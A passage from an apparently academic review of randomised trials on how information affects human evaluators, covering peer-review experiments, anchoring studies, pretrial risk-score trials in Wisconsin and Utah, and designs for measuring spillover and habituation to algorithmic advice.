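| *Annals of Neurology*: editors could reject papers before outside review | Average time to a decision fell from 48 to 18 days | 9.5% of papers accepted, compared with 12.5% (not statistically significant) |

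These examples support a weaker conclusion than Boudreau's. All three interventions were meant to save time or find more reviewers, and there was little reason to expect a deadline to change anyone's opinion of a paper. The *Annals of Neurology* trial had only 351 manuscripts. Boudreau calculated that reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points in acceptance rates would have required about 1,700 manuscripts in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a real change.

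Other trials did shift judgements. Boudreau describes one in which reviewers whose own research was slightly closer to or further from a proposal gave scores almost a point apart. Reviewers at Harvard also changed their scores after seeing invented scores. Boudreau counts this as a change in behaviour, although a score is surely a judgement. In a later version of the survey, Boudreau softens the claim to say that interventions often change behaviour "and sometimes scores and decisions", and adds that the experiments establish these responses more clearly than any improvement in judgement.

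As in the Harvard competitions, improvement is hard to show because researchers almost never observe the true quality of the work. Fake manuscripts with planted errors partly solve this problem. Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent one to reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers named only a minority of the errors, but just 15 of 203 reviews recommended acceptance. Boudreau takes this as a sign that peer review reliably filters out bad papers, even when reviewers cannot name all their flaws. But selective journals reject most papers anyway, so the researchers would have needed to send a sound version to other reviewers to find out whether the errors caused the rejections.

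### Who speaks first: the ICML 2020 trial

At large machine learning conferences, reviewers write independent reviews and then discuss the paper online. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the opinion of the reviewer who posts first has too much influence. The paper calls this herding, which means following others instead of acting on one's own information. It closely resembles anchoring, with the first comment as the anchor. If herding occurs, a paper's fate depends partly on whom the area chair asks to begin, and area chairs have no common rule for choosing.

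Stelmakh and colleagues ran the trial at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 4,625 papers under review when the discussions began. They wanted borderline papers, where herding was most likely to change the decision. According to an earlier version of the article (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), they chose papers with an average score between 2.7 and 4.5 on a six-point scale, at least one score of 3 or lower and at least one of 4 or higher. To limit the extra work, they asked each reviewer to open at most one discussion and contribute to at most one other. This left 1,544 papers, whose discussions involved 2,797 reviewers.

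For 755 randomly chosen papers, the organisers emailed the most positive reviewer and asked them to open the discussion. For the other 789, they asked the most negative reviewer. These reviewers had two days to post before everyone else heard that the discussion was open. The organisers then asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to contribute, whether or not the first reviewer had opened the discussion.

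The second request was necessary because many reviewers never join the discussion. At another conference, only 30% of reviewer assignments led to any messages. If the organisers had emailed only the most positive reviewer for some papers and only the most negative for others, they would have changed who took part as well as who went first, and either change could have caused a difference in acceptance. The second request seems to have worked, as the most positive reviewer joined the discussion of 79% of papers in both groups, and the most negative reviewer joined for 87% in one group and 84% in the other.

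| | Most positive reviewer asked to open | Most negative reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive reviewer opened the discussion | 53% | 9% |
| Most negative reviewer opened the discussion | 15% | 59% |
| Average initial score of reviewers who opened | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the average score from all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The emails clearly changed who spoke first, but there was no sign of herding. Average scores moved by the same tiny amount in both groups. The acceptance rate was four percentage points lower when the organisers had asked the positive reviewer to speak first. Herding would have raised it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher, p = 0.104).

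Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that letting area chairs start discussions as they like does not make conference decisions more arbitrary. They suggest two reasons why reviewers might resist herding when people in earlier group experiments did not. Reviewing is analytical work, which may make people rely less on mental shortcuts, and reviewers have already committed to a written opinion. If the second reason is right, reviewers are less swayed by other people's scores because they are anchored on their own. The trial could not test either explanation.

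The earlier version of the article also considers why herding might have gone undetected. Reviewers who opened discussions moved towards the group's average, with the positive ones lowering their scores by 0.10 points and the negative ones raising theirs by 0.20. A harsh reviewer who begins by softening may make everyone more generous, which would fit the higher acceptance rate in the group with negative openers. That group also had a higher rate among 937 papers with stronger disagreement (26% against 21%, p = 0.079). Stelmakh and colleagues treat neither difference as evidence, which is sensible, since they had predicted the opposite and thought of this explanation afterwards.

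### When evaluators do not do as they are asked

About half the reviewers whom the organisers asked to open a discussion did so. Dropping the other papers, or sorting all the papers by who actually spoke first, brings back the differences that random assignment removed. A positive reviewer who responds promptly may be unusually enthusiastic about the paper, and would have argued for it just as hard if speaking second.

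Stelmakh and colleagues therefore compared the papers by assigned group, whether or not the treatment was delivered as planned. The difference between groups compared this way is called the intention-to-treat effect, and in their trial it was −4 percentage points in acceptance. It estimates the practical effect of a conference asking positive reviewers to begin, given that many will not.

It does not say what happens when a positive reviewer *does* begin. If an email changes the opener for only some papers, any effect on those papers is diluted by the rest. Suppose a conference has 200 papers and asks the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of them. For the other half it asks nobody. To keep the arithmetic simple, both halves contain the same mix of papers:

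| Papers whose most positive reviewer would... | Number in each half | Accepted with a request | Accepted without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the discussion anyway | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Open it only if asked | 40 | 14 | 10 |
| Not open it even if asked | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 24 |

The intention-to-treat effect is 28% − 24%, or 4 percentage points. All of it comes from the 40 papers in the middle row, where the acceptance rate rises from 25% to 35%. The organisers cannot tell which papers these are, but they can count how often the positive reviewer opened the discussion in each half, which was 50% with a request and 10% without one. They can then recover the effect on the middle row:

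effect of a positive opener = intention-to-treat effect / difference in uptake = 4 / (0.50 − 0.10) = 10 percentage points.

Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. Comparing papers by who actually opened the discussion would have overstated it. Positive reviewers opened the discussion of 60 papers, and 22 of those were accepted (37%), compared with 30 of the other 140 (21%). This 15-point difference is 1.5 times the true effect, because reviewers who open discussions unprompted tend to be reviewing better papers.

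The formula gives the right answer only under certain assumptions, in addition to random assignment:

- The request affects the decision only by changing who opens the discussion. If it also makes a reviewer reread the paper and raise her score, the formula wrongly credits this to going first.
- No reviewer does the opposite of what the organisers ask, such as staying silent out of irritation when she would otherwise have begun.
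- A request about one paper does not affect decisions on others. This could fail if the conference has a fixed number of places, since accepting one paper then pushes out another.
- The request makes a substantial difference to uptake. If uptake rose by only two points, the organisers would multiply the effect by 50, and all the noise with it.

Even then, the answer applies only to papers where the request changed who opened the discussion. Reviewers who never open discussions might have a different influence if they did.

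Stelmakh and colleagues did not make this adjustment, but a rough version is possible. The requests changed the shares of discussions opened by the most positive and the most negative reviewer by 44 percentage points each. Dividing −4 by 0.44 gives an effect of about −9 percentage points for having the most positive reviewer begin instead of the most negative one, with a confidence interval from roughly −18 to +2. Because the requests went to both extremes, this also assumes that the effect is similar from paper to paper. The two-day head start could violate the first assumption if it led reviewers to write longer or more careful opening messages. The adjustment cannot make a non-significant result significant, because it scales the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor.

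### When nobody knows who complied

A more recent trial at the same conference shows how much the adjusted answer can depend on how researchers measure uptake. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied two policies at ICML 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Among reviewers who were happy with either policy and had suitable papers, the researchers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. They compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

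Reviewers under the permissive policy wrote 199 more characters on average (95% confidence interval 44 to 354). Their scores differed from the others' by 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) on a scale from 1 to 6.

Many reviewers broke the ban, however. In an anonymous survey of reviewers across the conference, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy, a difference of 69 percentage points. But when Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the randomised reviewers' reviews through software that detects AI-written text, it classified 51.8% of reviews under the ban and 64.6% of the others as at least partly AI-written, a difference of only 12.8 points.

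Dividing by the survey figure suggests that using a language model adds about 290 characters to a review, while dividing by the detector's figure suggests it adds more than 1,500. Reviews average around 3,500 characters. For the scores, the confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.1 points with the survey figure and from about −0.5 to 0.55 with the detector's. So the policy's near-zero effect on scores could mean that language models barely affect scores, or that they change scores by as much as half a point in either direction.

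Neither measure of uptake is reliable. People who break rules may not answer surveys about it, and Kim and colleagues excluded anyone the conference had already caught. The detector can be wrong, and it cannot show whether a reviewer used a model only to understand the paper. "Using a language model" can mean anything from fixing commas to having it write the whole review. Kim and colleagues therefore present their results as the effects of assigning reviewers to a policy, the only effects they could measure without knowing who had complied.

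### Conflicts of interest at a medical journal

The organisers of the herding trial could see who posted first, but when the treatment is a piece of information, researchers often cannot tell whether anyone read it. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, a trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading journal in its field. The journal requires authors to declare payments, grants and other ties that might influence their work. It normally shows these declarations to editors but not to reviewers, who also do not know the authors' names.

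The trial covered 1,480 manuscripts submitted between June 2014 and January 2018, and 838 people reviewed them. For each manuscript, software randomly assigned the first reviewer to see or not see the authors' conflict of interest declaration, then alternated the assignment for the rest. Within a day of receiving the manuscript, reviewers in the treatment group got an email with the declaration, or a statement that the authors had no conflicts. All the reviewers then filled in the journal's usual rating form. The main outcome was their rating, from 1 to 5, of how desirable it was to publish the manuscript.

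| Manuscripts | Average with declaration | Average without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Authors declared a conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Authors declared none | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

Declarations made no detectable difference, even when they revealed a conflict. In earlier research, the journal's editors had typically said that a difference of 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper, and the trial comfortably rules out an average effect that large. John and colleagues report no effect on the seven other ratings either, but one of their confidence intervals excludes zero. Reviewers who saw the declaration gave slightly higher ratings for how accurately the abstract reflected the study (0.10 points, 0.01 to 0.18). One such result among eight ratings is unsurprising, and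 there is no obvious reason why a declaration would improve anyone's view of an abstract.

The table is based on only 888 of the 1,480 manuscripts. The researchers wanted to compare reviews of the same paper, so they excluded papers without a completed review from each group. Some papers lacked one because reviewers never finished, and others because an early software error had put all their reviewers in the same group. About 9% of reviewers in the treatment group and 10% in the control group failed to submit a review, so the declarations do not seem to have driven people away.

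Of the reviewers in the treatment group who answered a later survey, 78% remembered the declaration. If the others had never taken it in, adjusting for partial compliance would raise the estimated effect from 0.04 to 0.05 (0.04/0.78), with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.18. Poor attention therefore cannot explain the result. Reviewers who had read about conflicts also agreed more strongly that the authors had conflicts, so they seem to have understood the declarations.

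Unlike an arbitrary number, a conflict of interest should sometimes affect a reviewer's opinion, so the lack of any effect could be a failure to use relevant information. In the survey, reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they knew how a declaration should affect their evaluation. But when John and colleagues asked what scores they would have given in the other group, their answers were almost the same as their real scores. It is unclear how much the scores should have changed, because, as they note, there is no consensus on what reviewers should do with a declaration, and many of the declared conflicts were things like government grants. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with conflicts reported commercial funding, where suspicion is easiest to justify. For those the difference was 0.03 points, but the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.30, so reviewers may have marked them down somewhat.

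In most earlier experiments, practising doctors who knew they were in a study read short invented abstracts with different declarations, and the declarations made the research seem less credible. John and colleagues suggest that seeing several abstracts in a row drew attention to the declarations, and that the doctors knew they were supposed to distrust industry funding. In the one earlier study that showed each doctor a single abstract, the declaration had no effect. That study was also a simulation, which suggests that how researchers present a case may matter as much as whether the decision is real.

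The earlier experiments also differed from the journal in who took part, how much they read and what they rated. The last difference matters because a paper can seem less credible and still be worth publishing. To isolate the effect of real consequences, researchers would have to give one group of people the same manuscripts and tell a random half of them that their scores would count.

### Do real stakes make anchoring smaller?

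Payments are one of the few areas where researchers have repeatedly tested anchoring both with and without real consequences. *Anchoring in payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) reports 16 field studies of real sales, in which 21,997 participants could pay whatever they wanted, and four studies in which 3,174 people made hypothetical payments. The anchor could be a suggested price, for example.

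Customers differ from professional evaluators because they spend their own money, need no expertise, and do not have to justify what they pay to an editor or a court of appeal. Their payments also cannot be compared with a correct price, and a suggested amount may give them useful information about what the seller expects. The studies are relevant here only because they show what can happen to anchoring when a choice costs money.

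*Anchoring in Payment* reports anchoring both with and without financial consequences, whereas an experiment on consumer goods mentioned earlier found it only in hypothetical decisions. The effect was as large and reliable in the hypothetical studies as earlier research had suggested, but much less dependable with real money. In the real sales, low anchors had more influence than high ones, and several features that should have strengthened anchoring, such as precise amounts and information about what other people pay, made no detectable difference.

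In the real sales, whether anchoring appeared depended less on the distance between two anchors than on how many ordinary payments lay between them. Suppose most customers would pay between $1 and $6 for a bag. Anchors of $20 and $50 are $30 apart, but almost nobody would normally pay an amount in between, so they may well have the same effect. Anchors of $2 and $5 are only $3 apart, but most of the usual payments lie between them, so they are more likely to lead customers to pay different amounts.

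If the same is true of reviewers, a funder whose scores nearly all fall between 5 and 8 would learn little from comparing anchors of 1 and 3. It would learn more by choosing anchors from its own past scores, as Jacowitz and Kahneman chose theirs from a calibration group. If a trial used only extreme anchors and found no effect, the choice of anchors might be the reason.

The payment studies do not justify assuming that judges or doctors anchor less when their decisions are real. Unlike a customer who overpays, a judge who sets too high a fine loses nothing directly, though a higher court may overturn the fine.

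### When a simulation is the better choice

A funder that wants to know whether sharing scores changes who gets its grants should run a field experiment, because it measures the effect on the funder's own reviewers under normal conditions, including their usual workload and tendency to ignore emails. A simulation is better when researchers need to know what an unbiased evaluator would do, or why evaluators respond as they do. Liu and colleagues, for example, could not have got their benchmark from real submissions.

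Simulations are the only acceptable option when a treatment would mislead evaluators about a real patient or defendant. They also make rare situations easier to study. A hospital might wait years for enough patients with the same unusual illness and misleading symptom, but researchers can write such a case in an afternoon and show it to 200 doctors.

Some researchers, including Mahoney, Emerson and Baxt, have combined the two approaches by sending invented manuscripts through a journal's normal review process. This works best where the evaluator judges a document, because someone who sees cases in person, such as an emergency doctor, would soon notice that a case was invented.

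A simulation can also follow up on a field experiment that finds no effect. After the herding trial, researchers could invent a paper and a discussion with four comments, then show each participant the same comments with either the most positive or the most negative first. Because the comments would be written in advance, nobody could ignore the request to begin, and the same people would appear to take part in every discussion. To recreate some of the pressure of a real conference, the researchers could set a deadline, give participants several other papers to review, and tell a random half that a senior colleague would read their comments. If the order mattered only for participants who were not told this, accountability would be a plausible reason why the real reviewers did not herd.

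## Assigning the information to cases or to evaluators

In the herding trial at the 2020 machine learning conference, the organisers randomised papers. In the 2026 trial of language models, they randomised reviewers, who had to follow the same policy for every paper. Both methods are sound, but they can give different answers because, when people judge many cases, earlier cases may affect how they judge later ones.

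### Cases, evaluators, groups or dates

Suppose a hospital wants to know how a computer's suggested diagnosis affects its doctors. It could randomise:

- each patient, so that every doctor sees the suggestion for about half of her patients
- each doctor, so that some always see the suggestion and others never do
- each ward, so that doctors who work together are all in the same group
- the date on which each doctor starts or stops seeing the suggestion

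Randomising patients is usually easiest, since the hospital can show the suggestion only for patients with even record numbers. It also compares each doctor with herself, so differences in caution between doctors matter little. Randomising doctors loses that comparison, which makes the results less precise, but no doctor has to switch back and forth between working with the computer and without it. A crossover design is a compromise in which each doctor works for a while with the suggestions and for a while without them, in random order.

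Randomising wards makes sense when doctors affect one another. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that doctors may talk each other into or out of trusting an algorithm, and may also compete for resources. If the algorithm's suggestions lead one doctor to send patients to intensive care, there may be no bed left for a patient whose doctor never saw a suggestion.

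Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with help from an algorithm. Of these, 189 randomised the people making the decisions, 52 randomised individual decisions and 11 randomised groups of people. Another 21 randomised nothing, because everyone worked first without the algorithm and then with it, and the method of one was unspecified.

### What it means for cases to be independent

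When researchers randomise cases, they usually assume that an evaluator's decision in one case does not depend on what she saw in the others. Let Zᵢ be 1 if she sees the information in case i and 0 if she does not, and let Dᵢ be her decision. In principle, Dᵢ could depend on the whole list Z₁, Z₂, ..., Zₙ. The assumption is that

Dᵢ(Z₁, Z₂, ..., Zₙ) = Dᵢ(Zᵢ),

so only the assignment of case i itself matters. Statisticians call this "no interference", and it forms part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. Spillover, an effect of the information shown in one case on decisions in other cases, violates it.

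A judge might normally set cash bail for 30% of defendants. If the court starts showing her a risk score in half of her cases, she may learn from the scores that she has been giving weight to the wrong factors, and start setting cash bail for 20% of defendants, whether or not she sees a score. A trial that randomises cases would compare 20% with 20% and find no effect, although the score has changed one decision in ten.

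Random assignment makes the cases in the two groups similar, but it does not solve this problem because the same judge still decides them all. The trial correctly estimates the effect of showing the score in one more case when about half of the others already have it. Few courts would want to show the score in only half of their cases permanently, and they want to know how decisions would differ if judges saw it in every case rather than in none.

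### The risk score in Dane County

The best-known trial of this kind took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person can go free on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to help the judge decide. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, be arrested for a new crime, or be arrested for a violent one. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

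In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court clerk numbered cases as they came in, and staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for all of them. They gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Nobody but the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the published analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in its first year. A single judge decided all these cases.

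Overall, the PSA seemed to make no difference. The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it. But the recommendation was sometimes for cash bail and sometimes for a signature bond, so its effects could cancel out. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, break the decisions down by recommendation, using a slightly updated version of the data. Their counts give these rates:

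| Share of cases in which the judge set cash bail | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both directions, so a researcher who looked only at the overall bail rate would have missed the effect. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

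To assess whether the judge's decisions became more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither without it. The second kind can't be observed, because nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

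Random assignment gets around this. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. So if correct releases are one percentage point more common in one group, unnecessary bail must be one point less common there:

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases).

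The trial therefore shows how much the judge's error rate differs with and without the PSA, even though the error rate itself is unknown. In Imai and colleagues' version of the data, people released on a signature bond and later arrested for a new crime made up 22.4% of the group without the PSA and 21.3% of the group with it. Those released and not arrested for a new crime made up 52.4% and 53.1%. So wrongful releases fell by about one percentage point and unnecessary bail by a little less. The total error rate fell by just under two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

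In their own analysis, which adjusts for defendants' characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues find no significant improvement in the accuracy of cash-bail decisions for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They also estimate that always following the PSA's recommendation would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. This may help explain why the judge's greater agreement with the PSA did not lead to fewer mistakes.

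### The same score in Utah

A later trial of the PSA covered four counties in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from it, again counting only each person's first arrest during the study. The researchers in Utah randomised defendants rather than case numbers, so someone arrested three times would have the PSA in all three files or in none.

This prevents one form of spillover. If a defendant's first arrest came with a PSA and the second without, the judge might remember the earlier score or find traces of it in the earlier decision. The Wisconsin researchers dealt with this by excluding repeat arrests from the analysis. Neither solution stops a judge from learning something from one defendant's score and applying it to another.

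The judges in Utah were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. They set cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases in the control group and 46.1% of all cases in the group with the PSA. Among cases with a recommendation of release, they set cash bail in roughly 80% without the PSA and 72% with it. Each group had roughly 5,000 cases, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

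The overall rate of release also rose, from 18.3% to 23.6%. The score had a visible overall effect in Utah because most of the differences between its recommendations and the judges' decisions were in the same direction. The judge was harsher than the recommendation in 52.7% of the control group and more lenient in 5.0%. In Wisconsin, the judge was harsher in 9.4% of the control group and more lenient in 20.7%.

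### Why influence is not bias

Both trials measure how much advice influences judges. As with the Harvard grant reviewers, that influence would be a bias only if the judges gave the advice more or less weight than it deserved.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, separates three questions that people often treat as one: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and how seeing its predictions changes judges' decisions. It concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Judges may disregard an accurate tool, so that it fails to improve their decisions, or be strongly influenced by an inaccurate one.

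These scores are informative but far from decisive, so an unbiased judge should move towards them at least a little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend, or to miss court, has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A useless tool would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one an AUC of 1.

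How much a judge should let the score change her decision depends on what else she knows. The judge in Wisconsin held a hearing, where the lawyers could talk about a defendant's job and family. The Utah judges decided from the file alone, which contained the charges, a short statement by the arresting officer and whatever the judge found in an online search of criminal records. With less information, they had more reason to rely on the PSA, so the change in Utah doesn't show automation bias. The judges might have relied on the score too much, too little or about the right amount, and *Triage Score* warns that the raw figures cannot show whether their decisions improved.

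Ben-Michael and colleagues come closest to testing for automation bias when they analyse cash-bail recommendations separately and ask whether the judge overrode the right ones. They find no significant improvement there either. But they judge each decision by how the defendant later behaved, and a sensible decision can turn out badly. If a defendant has an 80% chance of returning to court, based on the information in his file, releasing him may be correct even if he then disappears.

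### How exposure can change a judge's response

In both trials, judges saw the score in only about half of their cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this choice by the researchers may itself change how judges respond. In their model, a judge first forms her own view. If the recommendation agrees with it, there is nothing to decide. If they conflict, she follows the recommendation with a probability that Raji and Liu call her responsiveness. Most earlier work treats responsiveness as a fixed trait, but they let it depend on what the judge has seen so far:

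- In the treatment exposure model, a judge responds more when the score appears in a larger share of her cases. People like to be consistent, so she may not want to use a different procedure every other case.
- In the capacity constraint model, she responds less as she sees more warnings of high risk, because she can act on only so many of them.
- In the low trust model, she responds less as she sees more predictions that turn out to be wrong.

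The simplest version of the exposure model has a threshold. Suppose a judge heeds the score only if it appears in more than 60% of her cases. In 30% of cases, she would release the defendant but the recommendation is cash bail, and in the rest the two agree.

The court runs a trial with 200 cases and shows her the score in alternate cases, beginning with a case that has none. The score never appears in more than half of the cases she has seen, so she ignores it. It conflicts with her own judgement in 30 of the 100 cases where she sees it, and she follows her own judgement in all 30. Her bail rate is the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, and the court concludes that the score has no effect. If the court had shown her the score in every case from the start, she would have heeded it and changed her decision in about 60 of the 200 cases, or 30%.

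Responsiveness can also change gradually. In a linear version of the exposure model,

responsiveness = b + a × (share of cases with the score),

where b is her responsiveness before any exposure and a is the strength of the exposure effect. Let r be the share of cases in which the score conflicts with her view, again always in the same direction. Showing the score in half of the cases gives an estimated effect of r(b + a/2). Showing it in every case has an effect of r(b + a). The trial is too low by ar/2, which is Raji and Liu's result.

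Under the other models, the trial's estimate is too high instead. In the capacity constraint model, a trial that shows half of the scores also shows only half of the warnings, so the judge has more energy for each warning than she would under full use. The estimate is then too high by arh/2, where h is the share of scores that indicate high risk. The table gives an example for each model, with conflicts in 30% of cases and a equal to 0.4.

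| Model | Further assumptions | Decisions changed among cases with a score, in a half-and-half trial | Decisions changed under full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | b = 0.2 | 12% | 18% |
| Capacity constraint | b = 0.6, half of the scores indicate high risk | 15% | 12% |
| Low trust | b = 0.6, a quarter of the scores turn out wrong | 16.5% | 15% |

Raji and Liu's result for the low trust model depends on their assumption that the judge reacts to mistaken scores as a share of all her cases, including those without a score. It seems at least as natural for her to consider how often the scores she sees are wrong. That share would be a quarter both in the trial and under full use, so the two columns would be equal. The model also requires the judge to find out quickly whether a prediction was right. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this rules out many bail decisions, since nobody learns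 what a detained person would have done if released.

Raji and Liu also simulated judges with the Wisconsin data and found that changing the pattern of exposure could change the estimated effect as much as tenfold for one group of defendants. But they generated the simulated decisions from their own models, so the result shows how much exposure could matter if judges behave as the models assume, and is not evidence that real judges do. The Wisconsin judge did not follow the threshold model in the example, because agreement with the PSA rose even though the printout appeared in only half of the cases. The data are equally consistent with a milder exposure effect and with no exposure effect.

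Raji and Liu mainly suggest randomising judges as well as cases. One judge might see the score in all her cases and another in none. Economists often go further and vary the share treated from place to place. A court system with 40 judges could divide them into four groups of ten and show the score in none, a third, two thirds or all of their cases. If all the judges had the 60% threshold, the score would have no effect in the one-third group and a large effect in the groups with higher shares. This design can also reveal spillover directly. Without spillover, cases with no score should differ only by chance between judges who see scores in other cases and judges who never see them.

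### The spillover test in Wisconsin

Imai and colleagues checked whether earlier cases had affected later ones in their trial. The judge had made the 1,891 decisions on 274 dates. For each case, they calculated the share of cases on the previous hearing date that had come with a PSA. If those PSAs influenced decisions on the next hearing date, the bail rate on that date should vary with the share.

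The researchers tested whether the printouts on one hearing date affected decisions on the next. They took the decisions from every second date and replaced the assignments on the dates in between with random ones, many times over, to see how strong a link chance alone would produce. The real link was no stronger than many of the random ones (p = 0.71), so they found no evidence of spillover.

However, the test could have missed substantial spillover. In a simulation by Imai and colleagues, it had an 80% chance of detecting spillover only if the odds of a harsher decision were about 2.72 times as high after a day when every case had a PSA as after a day when none did. For a judge who sets cash bail in 25% of cases, that would mean an increase to about 48%, far larger than the direct effect of giving the judge a PSA. The dates had only about seven of these cases each on average, so the share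 with a PSA was often close to half, which left little variation for the test to use. Imai and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the result.

Raji and Liu's more basic objection is that the test measures effects of the previous hearing date, whereas in their models the judge responds to everything she has seen so far. After the first few weeks of a half-and-half trial, the share of cases in which she has seen the score settles near 50%. A judge who ignores the score because it appears too rarely will ignore it whether the previous hearing date had many printouts or few. The test would therefore show no effect, even if she would respond strongly to seeing the score every time.

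This objection seems right, and a longer trial with the same design would not answer it, because a single judge who always sees the score in half of her cases cannot show what she would do if she saw it in all of them. More hearing dates would help only with detecting effects that last from one day to the next. Imai and colleagues offer the restriction to first arrests as a reason to believe that cases did not affect one another, but it addresses only effects through returning defendants, and the same judge heard every case.

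### Randomising when people start and stop

Even evaluators who see the information in every case may respond to it differently in the hundredth case than in the first. A doctor may learn when a computer's suggestions are reliable, come to accept them without thinking, or get tired of them and stop reading. Wang and Baiocchi separate these changes by defining four effects, each a comparison of the same case under two different histories.

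Suppose that for a doctor's fiftieth patient, the chance of a correct diagnosis is as follows:

| Computer's suggestion for the first 49 patients | Suggestion for the fiftieth patient | Chance of a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Never shown | Not shown | 70% |
| Never shown | Shown | 80% |
| Always shown | Shown | 76% |
| Always shown | Not shown | 65% |

The global effect compares always having the suggestions with never having them (76 − 70 = +6 percentage points). The immediate effect is how much a suggestion helps a doctor who sees one for the first time (80 − 70 = +10). The habituation effect is the difference that past exposure makes when the suggestion is on the screen (76 − 80 = −4). The skilling effect is the difference that past exposure makes when the suggestion is suddenly removed (65 − 70 = −5).

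The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, so in this example a trial that reported only the +6 would hide that a benefit is wearing off. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, doctors need time to learn the tool, and the hospital could let them practise before using it on patients. If the signs are reversed, doctors may be growing too trusting or too dismissive. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing them to find out which. Researchers could also check how often doctors agree with wrong suggestions, which should rise with growing trust and fall with growing indifference.

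A negative skilling effect means that doctors have become worse at working without AI, as many people fear they will. This matters even to a hospital that plans to keep its AI tool, because doctors have to work without it when the computers break down.

Randomising individual patients cannot measure these effects without strong assumptions about how exposure builds up. If a computer flips a coin for every patient, only about one doctor in a thousand will have seen the suggestion for each of her first ten patients. Wang and Baiocchi instead assign each doctor a whole schedule. Their design extends the stepped-wedge trial, in which people start receiving a treatment at different, randomly chosen times. They add people who stop at different times, as well as some who always or never receive it, and call the result a stepped double wedge. With three periods, there are six schedules:

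| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Never | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Starts in period 2 | Not shown | Shown | Shown |
| Starts in period 3 | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |
| Stops in period 2 | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Stops in period 3 | Shown | Shown | Not shown |

In period 3, researchers can estimate all four effects by comparing pairs of rows:

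- global effect: "always" against "never"
- immediate effect: "starts in period 3" against "never"
- habituation effect: "always" against "starts in period 3"
- skilling effect: "stops in period 3" against "never"

All the comparisons are between doctors in the same period, because patients may be sicker in winter and doctors gain experience as the trial goes on. If researchers gave everyone the tool and compared the first month with the sixth, they would mistake such changes for habituation.

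Wang and Baiocchi define a period as a single decision in their mathematics. A hospital would probably use weeks or months, so the "immediate" effect would include whatever doctors learned during their first week or month with the tool. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same and gives one clear recommendation. A chatbot that adapts to each doctor would break the first assumption. If doctors influence one another, the researchers would have to assign schedules to whole wards or hospitals.

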